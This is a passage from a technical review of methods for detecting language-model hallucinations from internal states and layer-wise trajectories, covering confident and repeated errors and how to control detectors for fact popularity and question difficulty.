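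Cheang and colleagues claim in their subtitle that internal states "mainly reflect knowledge recall rather than truthfulness". Their detection scores fit this claim, but some of the agreement comes from the way they sorted the errors. They classed an error as associated if blocking attention to the subject greatly changed the prediction, so strong information flow from the subject is to be expected in these errors, as they acknowledge.

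They present two other interventions as independent support, altering the vectors at the subject and altering those at the last position. The first is not very independent, because changing the subject's vectors also changes what attention can read from them. The labels may also explain why answer probability performs so badly. Removing the subject can change a prediction concentrated on one name more than a prediction spread over a hundred names, so the threshold tends to select errors to which the model gave a high probability.

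Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, avoided this circularity by setting the strength of the association themselves. They invented 20,000 people with attributes such as a birth city and an employer, and trained small language models on biographies of half of them. A person's surname determined an attribute with probability $\rho$, and the attribute was otherwise random. Probes and probability-based detectors performed much worse as $\rho$ rose to 0.9. The same happened with a larger pretrained model that was further trained on the biographies.

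They found a similar pattern on SimpleQA in existing models, without intervening on them. They grouped the questions by how much the Wikipedia articles mentioning the question's entities overlapped with those mentioning the model's answer. For GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, detection steadily worsened as the overlap increased, and most detectors were barely better than chance in the group with the most overlap.

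The surname experiment also raises a problem for premise 2, which holds that fabricated answers do not settle as recalled ones do. A model that has never read about a person can still answer confidently from a link it has stored with the surname. Cheang and colleagues reduced this risk by leaving out relations that are easy to guess from a name, such as citizenship. If such guesses had often passed their threshold anyway, associated errors should have been common among obscure subjects, but they made up only 1% of answers there.

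The best probe still performs clearly above chance on associated errors in Llama, with an AUROC of 0.69 (95% confidence interval 0.66 to 0.72). The model therefore contains some information that distinguishes these errors from correct answers, but that information may not be about truth. If associated errors were more common for spouses than for dates of birth, for example, a probe could do better than chance by recognising the type of question. Repeating the test with the same mix of the four relations among right and wrong answers would check this.

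A training experiment further supports the recall interpretation. Cheang and colleagues trained Llama to refuse questions that had led to unassociated errors, while keeping its correct answers. On new questions, it refused 82% of those in the unassociated group, 28% of those in the associated group, and 29.5% of those it had previously answered correctly. The refusals generalised to other unassociated errors but did not separate associated errors from correct answers.

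### Evidence from settling layers

None of these experiments measured settling layers. Cheang and colleagues used no lens, Yu and colleagues applied theirs to the separate outputs of MLPs and attention layers instead of the residual stream, and Ruscio and Thompson looked for the right token's best result in the middle layers. Gupta and colleagues followed false answers through the layers but did not sort them by their dependence on the subject. The claim that associated errors settle at the same depth as correct answers is therefore an inference from other similarities. Cheang and colleagues have published their code, so others could test this by applying both lenses to the same prompts.

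Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) made the closest direct measurement in *The Alignment Paradox*. They measured the settling layers of answers to which models had given an average token probability of at least 0.95. For the instruction-tuned version of Mistral-7B, they compared 500 correct answers with 500 wrong ones that the model had also repeated when sampled again. Under the logit lens, both groups settled in the last 15% of the network, around layers 27 to 31 of 32, and their curves nearly overlapped. A detector based on settling layers would have little basis for separating the two groups, and a rule that treats late settling as suspicious would flag the correct answers too.

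It is unclear how many of these wrong answers were associated errors. In the PopQA questions, the wrong answers were most common for subjects with 10 to 10,000 monthly page views, so few concerned anyone as famous as Obama. Selecting both groups for high final probability makes their last layers more alike. The logit lens may also have hidden an earlier difference, since the wrong outputs in Jiang and colleagues' study seemed to emerge late under the logit lens but early under the tuned lens.

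Wrong answers took over much earlier in a model that takes sound as well as text. *Can We Read the Mind of an Audio LLM?* (2026) examined 73 clips that the model identified correctly from the audio but wrongly from a written caption. The wrong concept first took over at a median of 12% of the network's depth, about where correct answers first emerged, and the model typically never revised it. These errors looked stable, but the model may have taken them from an incomplete or misleading caption instead of recalling them.

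## Wrong answers given with high certainty or repeated across samples

Huang and colleagues compared correct answers with wrong answers that had a high final probability and that the model repeated when sampled again. Researchers call an error "confident" for either reason, and also when the answer settles in an early layer or the model's output includes a statement of certainty. An answer is often confident in one of these four senses but not in another, and only early settling describes how the prediction changes from layer to layer.

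### Four kinds of confidence

*Final probability* is the probability that the last layer gives to the answer. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues, 2025) reports that Mistral-7B-Instruct could name the publisher of *Harry Potter and the Prisoner of Azkaban*, but wrongly answered "J.K. Rowling" with a final probability of 0.99 when the question followed a child's request for help with a school project.

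*Repetition* is how often a model gives the same answer when a question is put to it several times with random sampling. In *The Detectability Gap*, Darshan and colleagues (2026) asked a model called LLaDA which sport Masahito Noto plays. Its answer was "baseball" all three times, but Noto is a footballer.

*Early settling* means the answer takes the top rank in an early layer and keeps it. In the audio model described above, for example, the wrong concept typically took over at about 12% of the network's depth and stayed.

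*Stated confidence* is what the model writes about its own certainty. Darshan and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B for the religion of St George's Cathedral. It replied three times that there are several cathedrals with that name and that it could not determine the answer. Under their rules this counts as a repeated error, although the reply expresses no confidence.

Sampling draws from the model's final probabilities, so final probability and repetition are related, but only loosely. In one of Simhi and colleagues' examples, Llama-3.1-8B named Miley Cyrus as the writer of "The Climb", which she sang but did not write. The first token of the answer had a probability of only 0.42, yet the sampled answers all had the same meaning. This may be because the same answer can begin with several different tokens, which share the probability between them.

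A high average probability does not guarantee repetition either. Huang and colleagues drew ten samples for each error whose tokens had an average probability of at least 0.95, and the instruction-tuned models consistently repeated 68.4% of these errors. An average of 0.95 per token still gives a ten-token answer a probability of only about 0.60 (0.95¹⁰), so the samples should vary somewhat.

Neither measure shows at which layer the answer settled. A token with a final probability of 0.99 could have led since layer 10 or taken the lead only at layer 31.

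### Errors on questions that the model can answer

A model may give a wrong answer with high certainty because it never learned the right one. Simhi and colleagues ruled this out by first testing whether the model had learned the right answer. They asked each question six times, after three worked examples. The model generated one answer by always choosing the top-ranked token and the other five by sampling at a temperature of 0.5, which favours likely tokens. It passed if all six answers exactly matched the reference answer.

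The questions came from TriviaQA and Natural Questions, two collections of general-knowledge questions. The later paper, *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025), reports that three models passed the test on about two thirds of the TriviaQA questions and one third of the Natural Questions. For fewer than 6% of questions, the model answered correctly in some attempts but not others.

They then asked the questions again with different introductions. One was about the child's school project. Another, with deliberate spelling mistakes, described two students, Alice and Bob, who only need half marks to pass a test. *HACK* added introductions in the voices of various characters and plain requests for accuracy. Even the requests for accuracy caused errors. When told to be "truthful and meticulously accurate", Llama-3.1-8B changed its answer for Greenland's national animal from the polar bear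 to the Arctic fox.

Between 3.7% and 13.9% of the answers that had passed the test became wrong, depending on the model, the dataset and the introduction. The new prompts contained one worked example instead of three, which may have caused some of these errors.

To check that the test identifies stored knowledge, Simhi and colleagues tried to correct the errors by steering. They computed the average difference between the model's internal vectors for right and wrong answers, then added it to the output of 48 attention heads. On TriviaQA, this corrected 13% to 21% of the errors on questions the model had passed, but only 5% to 7% of those on questions it had failed six times. The difference supports their classification but is not conclusive, because almost any disturbance might restore an answer that the model readily gives with another introduction.

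### Where certainty begins

Both papers measure certainty in three ways: the probability of the answer's first token, the gap between that probability and the second most likely token's, and *semantic entropy*, which groups sampled answers by meaning. Semantic entropy is zero when all the samples mean the same thing, so low values count as high certainty.

Each measure needs a threshold. Simhi and colleagues chose the value $T^*$ that makes the fewest mistakes if one treats every certain answer as right and every uncertain answer as wrong:

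$$T^* = \arg\min_t \big(W(t) + R(t)\big)$$

Here $W(t)$ is the number of wrong answers with a certainty score above $t$, and $R(t)$ is the number of right answers with a score below $t$. Suppose four wrong answers score 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9, and four right answers score 0.3, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.95. A threshold of 0.65 misclassifies two answers, the wrong one at 0.9 and the right one at 0.3, and no threshold misclassifies fewer. One of the four wrong answers, or 25%, then counts as high-certainty.

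The sets of right and wrong answers must be the same size, as they are here. The models got far more of these questions right than wrong, so with the natural proportions the best threshold would be lower, because that would misclassify fewer right answers, and more errors would count as certain. Simhi and colleagues used equal numbers to make the test stricter.

In *HACK*, between 9% and 43% of the errors that models made despite knowing the answer were above the certainty threshold, across six models, both datasets and all three measures. The choice of measure alone can change this share a lot. For Mistral-7B on Natural Questions, it was 39.6% by first-token probability and 20.0% by semantic entropy.

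What counts as "high certainty" varies across these results. In one test, the threshold for the base version of Mistral-7B was a probability of about 0.5. One example in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* has a probability of just 0.31, far below the 0.95 that Huang and colleagues required. Instruction-tuned models come closer to that standard. In the Mistral-7B test, about 20% of the base model's errors had a probability of 0.5 or more, while about 20% of Mistral-7B-Instruct's had 0.9 or more.

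Huang and colleagues found a similar increase on a larger scale. They gave 22,267 questions to the base and instruction-tuned versions of five models. Errors with an average token probability of at least 0.95 were 10 to 35 times as common after tuning. In Mistral-7B, their number rose from 97 to 1,366.

Some of the high-certainty errors may not be errors. In the example with a probability of 0.31, Gemma was asked for the measure of the number of species in an area and answered "species richness". That is the standard term, but the reference answer is "biodiversity". Gemma-Instruct named Molly Parker as the actress who played the mother in *Lost in Space*, while the reference answer is June Lockhart. Lockhart played the role in the 1960s series, and Parker played it in the 2018 remake.

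Simhi and colleagues removed 10% to 45% of the apparent errors to exclude synonyms and near matches, but these two remained. Correct answers marked wrong can inflate the share of high-certainty errors, because they are likely to have a high probability.

Certainty is also a poor guide to correct answers. In Huang and colleagues' study, 5,125 of Mistral-7B-Instruct's correct answers had an average token probability below the 0.95 threshold, even though the model had answered those questions correctly six times out of six. Only 4,133 correct answers reached the threshold.

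Simhi and colleagues found that high-certainty errors recurred across different introductions more often than randomly chosen errors did, so they are not just random noise. The high-certainty errors also had shorter first tokens than the low-certainty ones. If a token's length is related to how common it is, predictions for the two kinds of error could settle at different layers only because of spelling.

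### Repeated and varying errors

Other researchers define confident errors by repetition. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) took each wrong answer, sampled 15 more answers to the same question, and called the error self-consistent if all 15 had the same meaning as the original. They then compared four kinds of detector on equal numbers of self-consistent and varying errors. The ranges below cover four models and two datasets.

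| Detector | AUROC on repeated errors | AUROC on varying errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer | 0.46 to 0.63 | 0.65 to 0.86 |
| Stated confidence | 0.53 to 0.75 | 0.67 to 0.85 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.36 to 0.54 | 0.82 to 0.92 |
| Probe on the model's internal vectors | 0.75 to 0.86 | 0.86 to 0.96 |

Tan and colleagues measured stated confidence by asking the model whether its answer was true and taking the probability of "True". This measure detected repeated errors better than the probability of the answer did in six of the eight comparisons. A model can therefore repeat a wrong answer every time and still tend to give "True" a lower probability for that answer than for its correct ones.

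Repeated errors may also matter more as models grow. Across nine Qwen and Llama models, larger ones made fewer errors that varied across samples on science questions, but about as many repeated ones. The repeated errors differed between models: Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B repeatedly gave a wrong answer.

Darshan and colleagues used a looser definition than Tan and colleagues. They gave questions from TriviaQA, HotpotQA and PopQA to LLaDA, Dream, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, and took three samples per question. If none contained the right answer, they classified the error as repeated when at least two samples agreed and as varying otherwise. A wrong answer that comes up in half of all samples would meet this definition half the time, but would meet Tan and colleagues' definition only about once in 33,000 attempts.

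Scoring each question by the disagreement between its three answers gave an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.96 for varying errors but only 0.34 to 0.55 for repeated ones. Much of this gap is circular, because agreement between the samples determines both the type of error and the detector's score. The disagreement score correlated at −0.94 to −1.00 with the share of samples giving the most common answer.

An invented example shows the circularity. Suppose all three samples agree for 60 of 100 questions counted as correct, two agree for 25, and none agree for 15. A varying error always has the highest possible disagreement, so it scores above 85 of these questions and ties with 15, for an AUROC of 0.93. Suppose also that all three samples agree in half of the repeated errors and only two agree in the other half. These errors have an AUROC of 0.51. The definitions alone produce a gap of about 0.41, which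 is within the range that Darshan and colleagues report.

The comparison group makes repeated errors look even harder to detect. A question counts as wrong only if all three samples are wrong, so a question with one right answer and two different wrong ones goes in the correct group. Its samples disagree, which raises that group's scores.

To reduce the circularity, Darshan and colleagues kept the classification but replaced the detector's score with two new ones. One compares the words in the full replies, and the other uses a separate model to compare their meanings.

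| Score | Repeated errors | Varying errors | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement between answers | 0.34 to 0.55 | 0.80 to 0.96 | 0.35 to 0.46 |
| Difference in words | 0.46 to 0.75 | 0.69 to 0.88 | 0.13 to 0.29 |
| Difference in meaning | 0.53 to 0.81 | 0.63 to 0.89 | 0.08 to 0.26 |

The gap shrank but remained positive for every model and dataset. These scores are still not fully independent, because three replies that give the same answer will usually have similar words and meanings. In another test with 18 samples per question, Darshan and colleagues used nine to classify the errors and the other nine to score them. The gap was clear on TriviaQA and HotpotQA, but the gap in meaning was only 0.02 on PopQA. This test used only one model and 50 questions per dataset. The second nine samples also reflect the model's same tendency to repeat an answer, so separating them from the first nine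 removes only chance variation.

The share of repeated errors is less certain than the gap. It ranged from 59% to 77% in LLaDA, Qwen and Llama, but only from 16% to 30% in Dream. When Darshan and colleagues counted two answers as the same only if each implied the other, LLaDA's share on PopQA fell from 65% to 20%.

Whether a wrong answer is repeated also depends on the model, not just the question. On 347 questions, both LLaDA and Dream were wrong. In 181 of these cases, LLaDA repeated its answer while Dream's answers varied, and in 17 the reverse happened. When asked for Charles Dickens's unfinished last novel, LLaDA answered *Bleak House* three times, while Dream gave three different wrong answers. The rarity of a fact or the number of steps in a question therefore cannot by itself explain why a model repeats an error.

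### A repeated error about an obscure subject

*Bleak House* is at least a novel by Dickens, so LLaDA may have answered from a stored link, as in the associated errors described earlier. "Baseball" probably has a different origin, because Noto is an obscure footballer and LLaDA may have stored nothing about which sport he plays. Baseball is popular in Japan, so the model may have associated the name with Japan and given a common answer for Japanese athletes. This is an inference, and Darshan and colleagues mention a default to popular answers only as an untested hypothesis.

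If the inference is right, the answer is a highly repeatable fabrication in the narrow sense. It would also be difficult for both explanations of unstable predictions, because they imply that a wrong answer about a rare subject has a late or unstable trajectory. A default answer like "baseball" might settle early, since the type of question and the name already make it likely and the word is common.

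Darshan and colleagues tested whether a subject's popularity predicts repetition on PopQA and found an AUROC of 0.41. If the score rises with page views, repeated errors were about somewhat less popular subjects than varying errors were. This result does not show where the repeated answers came from. One way to find out would be to ask LLaDA about invented Japanese athletes. If it answered "baseball" just as reliably, the answer would not depend on anything it had learned about Noto.

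### Trajectories over denoising steps

*The Detectability Gap* also includes a detector that uses a trajectory over denoising steps instead of layers. LLaDA and Dream, both diffusion language models, start with a reply of blank positions and fill them in over 128 steps, running the whole network at each step. The detector uses the step at which each answer token becomes fixed, the model's confidence in the token beforehand, and the change in confidence at that step. It processes one sample at a time, so it has no information about whether other samples agree.

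The detector's AUROC ranged from 0.60 to 0.79 for repeated errors and from 0.64 to 0.89 for varying ones. Repeated errors were harder to detect on all three datasets in both models. The difference in AUROC was statistically significant on every dataset for LLaDA (0.09 to 0.12) but only on PopQA for Dream (0.16). This evidence avoids most of the circularity of the other comparisons. It suggests that repeated errors can leave traces in a single run, even though LLaDA's average confidence was almost identical for right and wrong answers.

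These results don't apply directly to layers. A diffusion model reads the tokens it has already filled in, so an early choice can influence the rest of the reply. A lens's prediction at an intermediate layer has no such effect, because the model never receives it as input. The detector also combines timing with levels of confidence, so its success may not come from stability. Darshan and colleagues also didn't compare questions of equal rarity or difficulty. Still, a detector based on layer trajectories may also score well on errors as a whole while missing many repeated ones, so researchers should report its performance on repeated errors and other errors separately.

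### Which kinds would defeat an instability detector

A detector that looks for late settling always misses wrong answers that settle early. It misses wrong answers with the other three kinds of confidence only if they also tend to settle early, or if right and wrong answers settle equally late. Huang and colleagues' results, described earlier, support the second possibility for errors that have high final probability and are repeated across samples.

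They also measured the gap between the scores of the top two tokens. For the wrong answers, it stayed near zero for most of the network and exceeded 4 only in the last 15% of the layers. A gap of 4 makes the top token about 55 times as probable as the runner-up ($e^4$). When the gap is near zero, small updates can change the top token, so the number of changes may be a poor indicator of whether the answer is right.

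Kim, Yoo and Oh (2025), in *On the Effect of Uncertainty on Layer-wise Inference Dynamics*, used the tuned lens to compare right and wrong predictions from five models on 11 datasets. Both kinds of prediction followed largely aligned trajectories, with confidence rising abruptly at similar layers. This makes it less likely that Huang and colleagues' result comes only from using the logit lens. But Kim and colleagues used wrong predictions to represent uncertainty and did not separate out the confident ones. They also found some evidence that more capable models may process uncertain predictions differently.

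None of these studies compared an instability detector that reads layers with repetition alone or with stated confidence. Darshan and colleagues tested repetition, but over denoising steps rather than layers. Testing stated confidence needs particular care because a model that expresses doubt begins its reply with different words, which can change the trajectory regardless of the answer. A fair test would record the answer's trajectory before asking the model how sure it is.

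## How to separate fabrication from rarity and difficulty

A detector can score well on errors overall for reasons unrelated to fabrication. To find the reason, researchers have to compare answers that differ in one respect and match in others. Which respects need to match depends on the causal relationships among them.

### What causes what

Five quantities matter here: how rare the fact is, how difficult the question is, whether the model has stored the fact, whether its answer is right, and when that answer settles. The plausible links between them are:

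- Rarity affects knowledge, because a model is less likely to store a link that its training text seldom made.
- Knowledge affects correctness, because a model without the fact has to guess.
- Knowledge affects the trajectory, if the claim about fabrication is true.
- Rarity may also affect the trajectory when the model knows the fact. Obscure answers often have rare first tokens, which settle later, and weakly stored links might take more layers to retrieve.
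- Difficulty affects correctness and may affect the trajectory, for example through an extra step.

The dispute is whether predictions about rare facts settle late only because the model often lacks those facts. If so, predictions about an obscure fact it has stored would settle as early as those about a famous one, and late settling would be a sign of missing knowledge. Rarity would then be the cause of what the detector is meant to find, rather than a rival explanation. If predictions about stored rare facts also settle late, rarity is a confounder, because some of the delay has nothing to do with fabrication.

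In *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, Hansen and Wang (2026) had to make the same distinction for a video model that predicts how a scene will change after an action. One of their warning signals resembles trajectory instability because it measures how much the predicted next frame changes between successive computation steps. The signal was also high in scenes with a lot of motion, so they divided it by the amount of motion. They did not divide by the amount of training data for each situation, because they regard missing data as the cause of the errors, and correcting for it would have removed what they wanted to detect.

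The right control also depends on whether the aim is to predict errors or to explain them. Someone who wants to warn users about wrong answers can use any cue that works, including popularity. Ni and colleagues added popularity measures to the model's own confidence, and the average confidence in wrong answers fell from 0.765 to 0.254 across six models and three datasets. For this purpose, a trajectory detector has to improve on information that is easier to obtain, such as page views. Explaining the signal requires comparing right and wrong answers that are equally rare and equally difficult, and a detector can pass either test without passing the other.

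### An invented example

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions about popular subjects, 80% of them correctly, and 1,000 about rare subjects, 20% of them correctly. Its answers settle late for 20% of the popular questions and 70% of the rare ones, and these rates are the same for right and wrong answers. A detector flags every answer that settles late.

| Questions | Right, late | Right, early | Wrong, late | Wrong, early |
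|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popular | 160 | 640 | 40 | 160 |
| Rare | 140 | 60 | 560 | 240 |
| Both | 300 | 700 | 600 | 400 |

For a yes-or-no score, the AUROC is the average of two shares: the wrong answers that the detector flags and the right answers that it leaves alone. In the pooled data, these are 60% and 70%:

$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{0.60 + 0.70}{2} = 0.65$$

The shares are 20% and 80% in the popular group, and 70% and 30% in the rare group. The AUROC is 0.5 within each group, so the pooled figure comes entirely from the difference between the groups, as in the earlier example of famous and obscure subjects.

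The detector raises a false alarm on 70% (140 of 200) of the right answers about rare subjects, such as little-known villages, and misses 80% (160 of 200) of the wrong answers about popular ones, such as celebrities. The overall figures don't show this. They make the detector look useful, because two thirds of the 900 flagged answers are wrong, compared with half of all answers.

With a real difference added to the example, right answers settle as before, but wrong answers settle late for 40% of the popular questions and 90% of the rare ones.

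| Measure | No real difference | Real difference |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled AUROC | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| AUROC among popular questions | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| AUROC among rare questions | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Right rare answers flagged | 70% | 70% |
| Wrong popular answers missed | 80% | 60% |
| AUROC of popularity alone | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| AUROC of popularity and settling combined | 0.80 | 0.83 |

The pooled AUROC of 0.75 greatly overstates the real difference, which corresponds to an AUROC of 0.60. The false alarm rate for rare subjects is still 70%, because nothing has changed for correct answers. In both scenarios, flagging every question about a rare subject, without looking inside the model, works better than the trajectory detector.

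### Baselines that never see the model

The last two rows of the table suggest a formula for the value that a trajectory adds to prediction:

$$\text{gain} = \text{AUROC}(\text{popularity and trajectory}) - \text{AUROC}(\text{popularity})$$

The gain is 0 without the real difference and about 0.03 with it. Comparing the two detectors directly would be misleading, because in the second scenario the trajectory scores 0.05 lower than popularity even though it carries information that popularity lacks. Researchers should also fit the popularity baseline separately for each model, because *Beyond Questions* found that popularity predicts errors differently across models.

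Popularity is only one of the cues in a question. In *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025) measured how well all such cues together predict whether a model will answer correctly. They passed each question through a small sentence encoder with 22.7 million parameters, then trained a classifier on its output to predict whether Llama-3-8B would be right. The encoder had no access to Llama and presumably knew few of the facts, but the classifier still reached an AUROC of 0.67 to 0.83 across six datasets.

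They describe several shortcuts that make this possible. A model may be good at science and poor at history, so the topic alone predicts many errors. The answer to a question with two listed options is easier to guess than the answer to an open one. Some datasets accept only one of several correct answers, such as "physics" for Daniel Bernoulli's field, so the topic also predicts which correct answers will be marked wrong.

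To estimate what a detector learns from the model itself, Seo and colleagues subtract the question-only score:

$$\text{model-side contribution} \approx \text{AUROC}(\text{internal vectors}) - \text{AUROC}(\text{question only})$$

This works only if the internal vectors contain the same cues as the question, as a full hidden state probably does. A settling layer is a single number, so it cannot represent all of the topic, the type of question and the fame of the subject. Seo and colleagues don't apply the subtraction to single confidence scores for a similar reason. For a trajectory score, it is better to compare the question-only classifier with the same classifier after adding the trajectory.

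In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) applied a stricter version of this control to probes on the hidden state at the end of the prompt. Kazei compared each probe with the best of four baselines, which used the question's words, numerical features, topic and expected difficulty. For Qwen3-1.7B, the best probe of correctness was only 2.4 percentage points more accurate than the best baseline on all 784 questions. On a balanced sample from PopQA, the margin was 24.9 points for Llama 3.2 3B and 4.4 for Qwen3-1.7B. Whether internal signals improve on predictions from the question alone therefore depends heavily on the model.

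Small margins need some caution. Kazei chose the best of 29 layers for the probe but only the best of four baselines, so the probe had more chances to do well by luck. The same problem arises when researchers try several layers, lenses and measures of instability and report the best. They should make that choice on one set of questions and report results on another.

Another model's trajectory can also serve as a baseline. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) identifies agreement between models as a confounder, because models tend to fail on the same questions and a probe can learn which questions those are without using anything specific to the model under test. Researchers could use the settling layer in one model to predict another model's errors. If it predicted them as well as the second model's own settling layer did, the signal would reflect the question rather than the model. The most informative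 questions are those that only one of the two models gets right.

### Scores within popularity bins

Baselines test whether a trajectory helps with prediction. To test the explanation, researchers can sort questions into bins of similar popularity, compute the AUROC $A_b$ within each bin $b$, and average the results. If a bin has $r_b$ right and $w_b$ wrong answers, weighting by the number of right-wrong pairs gives:

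$$A_{\text{within}} = \frac{\sum_b r_b w_b A_b}{\sum_b r_b w_b}$$

*Confidence Comes from Experience* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used this method to control for difficulty, measured by how many of three other models solved a task. The study tested three confidence scores for four models on nine benchmarks: the model's stated confidence, its past success rate on similar tasks, and a combination of that success rate with a revised statement of confidence.

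| Score | AUROC on all tasks | AUROC with difficulty held constant |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.765 | 0.736 |
| Past success rate | 0.834 | 0.778 |
| Combined score | 0.844 | 0.788 |

All three scores fell but stayed well above chance, so they measured more than difficulty. The size of the fall varied between benchmarks. The combined score fell from 0.837 to 0.833 on one set of exam questions and from 0.865 to 0.722 on a set of programming tasks. A correction measured on one dataset therefore can't be applied to another. These scores don't come from layers, but the same calculation would work for settling layers.

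Weighting by pairs gives little weight to bins with few right answers. Cheang and colleagues found that Llama's accuracy was 5% for the least popular subjects and 52% for the most popular. At those rates, a thousand questions from each group would give 47,500 and 249,600 right-wrong pairs, so the average would mostly describe popular subjects. Researchers should report every bin as well as the average.

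Some test sets remove the link between popularity and the outcome by design. *SpanUQ* (2026) describes a detector that predicts uncertainty for short passages of text. Its test set of biographies included a balanced range of uncertainty levels, so the average uncertainty was about the same for famous and obscure people (0.29 to 0.32). In the training data, it was 0.16 for famous people and 0.48 for obscure ones. The detector's AUROC for the most obscure group was 0.937, less than two points below its score for the most famous. A detector of popularity alone would have done poorly on this test. However, users would not encounter the same mixture of cases, and the target was uncertainty rather than error.

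### Noisy proxies and small samples

Bins work only as well as the measure of popularity behind them. Return to the first scenario in the invented example, where settling has no relation to correctness within either group. Now suppose that page views put 20% of the popular questions in the rare bin and 20% of the rare ones in the popular bin. The supposedly rare bin then contains 680 wrong answers, of which 456 settle late, and 320 right answers, of which 144 settle late:

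$$A_{\text{rare bin}} = \frac{0.67 + 0.55}{2} \approx 0.61$$

The popular bin gives the same figure. A 20% mislabelling rate therefore produces a within-bin AUROC slightly above the 0.60 that a real difference produced earlier. Bins that are too wide have a similar effect, because popularity still varies within them.

A better proxy reduces this problem. *KGHaluBench* (2026), a test of factual knowledge, combines page views with the length of an entity's Wikipedia page, the number of links to it from other entities and several other counts. Combining measures helps when their errors differ, but these measures all describe the entity rather than its link with the answer. The benchmark also weights each type of entity by its average question score. If those scores come from models' answers, controlling for the combined measure would remove part of what a detector should predict.

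Researchers can also estimate how much confounding a noisy proxy leaves behind by moving a random 5%, 10% and 15% of questions into the wrong bin and recomputing the AUROC each time. If the AUROC rises with the added noise, the proxy's existing noise has probably inflated it too. Researchers can make a rough correction by extending the curve back towards zero noise if they can estimate the proxy's original error rate.

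Small samples cause a different problem. If a score has no relation to correctness and few ties, the standard error of the AUROC for $r$ right and $w$ wrong answers is:

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{r + w + 1}{12\,r\,w}}$$

A thousand questions from Cheang and colleagues' least popular group would give about 50 right and 950 wrong answers. The AUROC's standard error would then be 0.042, so chance alone could easily produce a value between 0.42 and 0.58. With 4,000 questions, about 200 answers would be right, and the range would narrow to between 0.46 and 0.54. Adding only wrong answers would make little difference, because the small number of right answers limits the precision.

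Kazei's test on obscure facts included 153 questions whose answers were probably in the training data but which the models were likely to get wrong. Qwen3-1.7B got about 51 of them right. On these questions, the probe was 2.5 points less accurate than the best baseline. This result gives no evidence of a correctness signal beyond what the question itself provides, but the sample is too small to rule out a modest one. The questions also mix rarity with difficulty. For example, one asks who won Best Actor at the 1968 Academy Awards ceremony, a little-remembered fact about a very famous award.

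### Matched pairs and regression

Instead of sorting questions into bins, researchers can match each wrong answer with a right one. The score is the share of pairs in which the wrong answer settles later, with ties counting half. For $N$ pairs with settling layers $d_i^{\text{wrong}}$ and $d_i^{\text{right}}$:

$$S = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\mathbf{1}[d_i^{\text{wrong}} > d_i^{\text{right}}] + \tfrac12\,\mathbf{1}[d_i^{\text{wrong}} = d_i^{\text{right}}]\right)$$

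Chance is 0.5. The closest match is two answers to the same question, as in the pairs described earlier, but Lu (2026) found in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* that even these pairs leave something uncontrolled. Lu sampled eight answers to each of a large set of mathematics and film questions, picked one right and one wrong answer where a question had both, and asked the model whether each was correct.

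The model usually endorses its right answers and rejects its wrong ones, so a probe trained on correctness could be detecting either correctness or the model's endorsement. Lu separated the two by looking at right answers that the model rejected and wrong answers that it endorsed. A direction in the model's vectors, fitted only to the average difference between right and wrong answers, scored the endorsed wrong answers higher than the rejected right ones. It did so in all eight tests in which Lu fitted the direction on one subject and applied it to the other. An instability signal that remains after perfect matching might likewise reflect whether the model endorses its answer, in which case it would miss the confident errors that most need detecting.

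To form pairs, Lu could use only questions that the model sometimes answered correctly and sometimes incorrectly. This excluded questions that a model always gets wrong, which are the most likely source of fabrications. Lu also required the model to assess both answers with fairly high confidence. The final sets contained between 362 and 2,775 questions, depending on the model and subject.

The order in which a detector receives two answers can also affect its scores. Kirin reports that a scorer for pairs of answers had learned to score the first one higher, which inflated its results because the test always put the better answer first. Scoring each pair in both orders solved the problem. A settling layer computed separately for each answer doesn't depend on their order.

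When exact matches are scarce, researchers can adjust for popularity statistically. The *partial correlation* between settling $s$ and error $e$, holding rarity $z$ constant, is:

$$r_{se\cdot z} = \frac{r_{se} - r_{sz}\,r_{ez}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{sz}^2)(1-r_{ez}^2)}}$$

In the first scenario of the invented example, late settling correlates at 0.30 with error and 0.50 with rarity, and rarity correlates at 0.60 with error. Since 0.50 × 0.60 = 0.30, the partial correlation between late settling and error, holding rarity constant, is zero. A logistic regression can hold several variables constant at once by predicting error from the settling layer, popularity, the number of steps, answer length and token frequency together.

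Both methods assume that the effects have a fairly simple shape. If settling layers rise steeply among the rarest subjects but hardly change elsewhere, a straight-line adjustment removes only some of the confounding. Both methods also work poorly when a variable has a narrow range. Ni and colleagues measured the partial correlation between a model's confidence and the number of Wikipedia articles that mention both the question's entity and the model's answer. For ChatGPT's answers about songs, it was 0.66 among wrong answers but only 0.18 among right ones. According to them, the second figure is low because right answers mostly concern well-documented facts and have uniformly high confidence, which leaves little variation to correlate.

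The same problem can undermine the most important comparison here, between settling depth and popularity among right answers alone. If nearly all the right answers concern fairly well-known subjects, a weak correlation does not rule out that predictions settle later for rare facts. Researchers need to include many more questions about obscure subjects than about famous ones, so that they get enough right answers about obscure subjects.

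### Matching the answer itself

The popularity of the answer can confound results even when the subjects are equally well known. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* grouped multiple-choice responses by the popularity of the option the model chose. Accuracy fell from 45% for the least popular choices to 3% for the most popular, while average confidence stayed between 0.54 and 0.59. The size of this drop presumably depends on which wrong options a test includes.

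Comparing questions that get the same answer from the model is a simple way to control for the answer. If the model answers "Chicago" for 40 basketball players and is right about 15 of them, the first token, its frequency, the answer's length and the city's fame are identical for all 40. If predictions settle differently for the 15 right answers than for the 25 wrong ones, the cause must be something else, such as the players' fame or the question's wording. Matching those too leaves knowledge as the main remaining explanation.

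This design works only for answers that a model gives often, and those tend to be default guesses. Some of the 15 right answers may therefore be lucky guesses, produced in the same way as the wrong ones. That would make the two groups look alike even if fabrication affects the trajectory.

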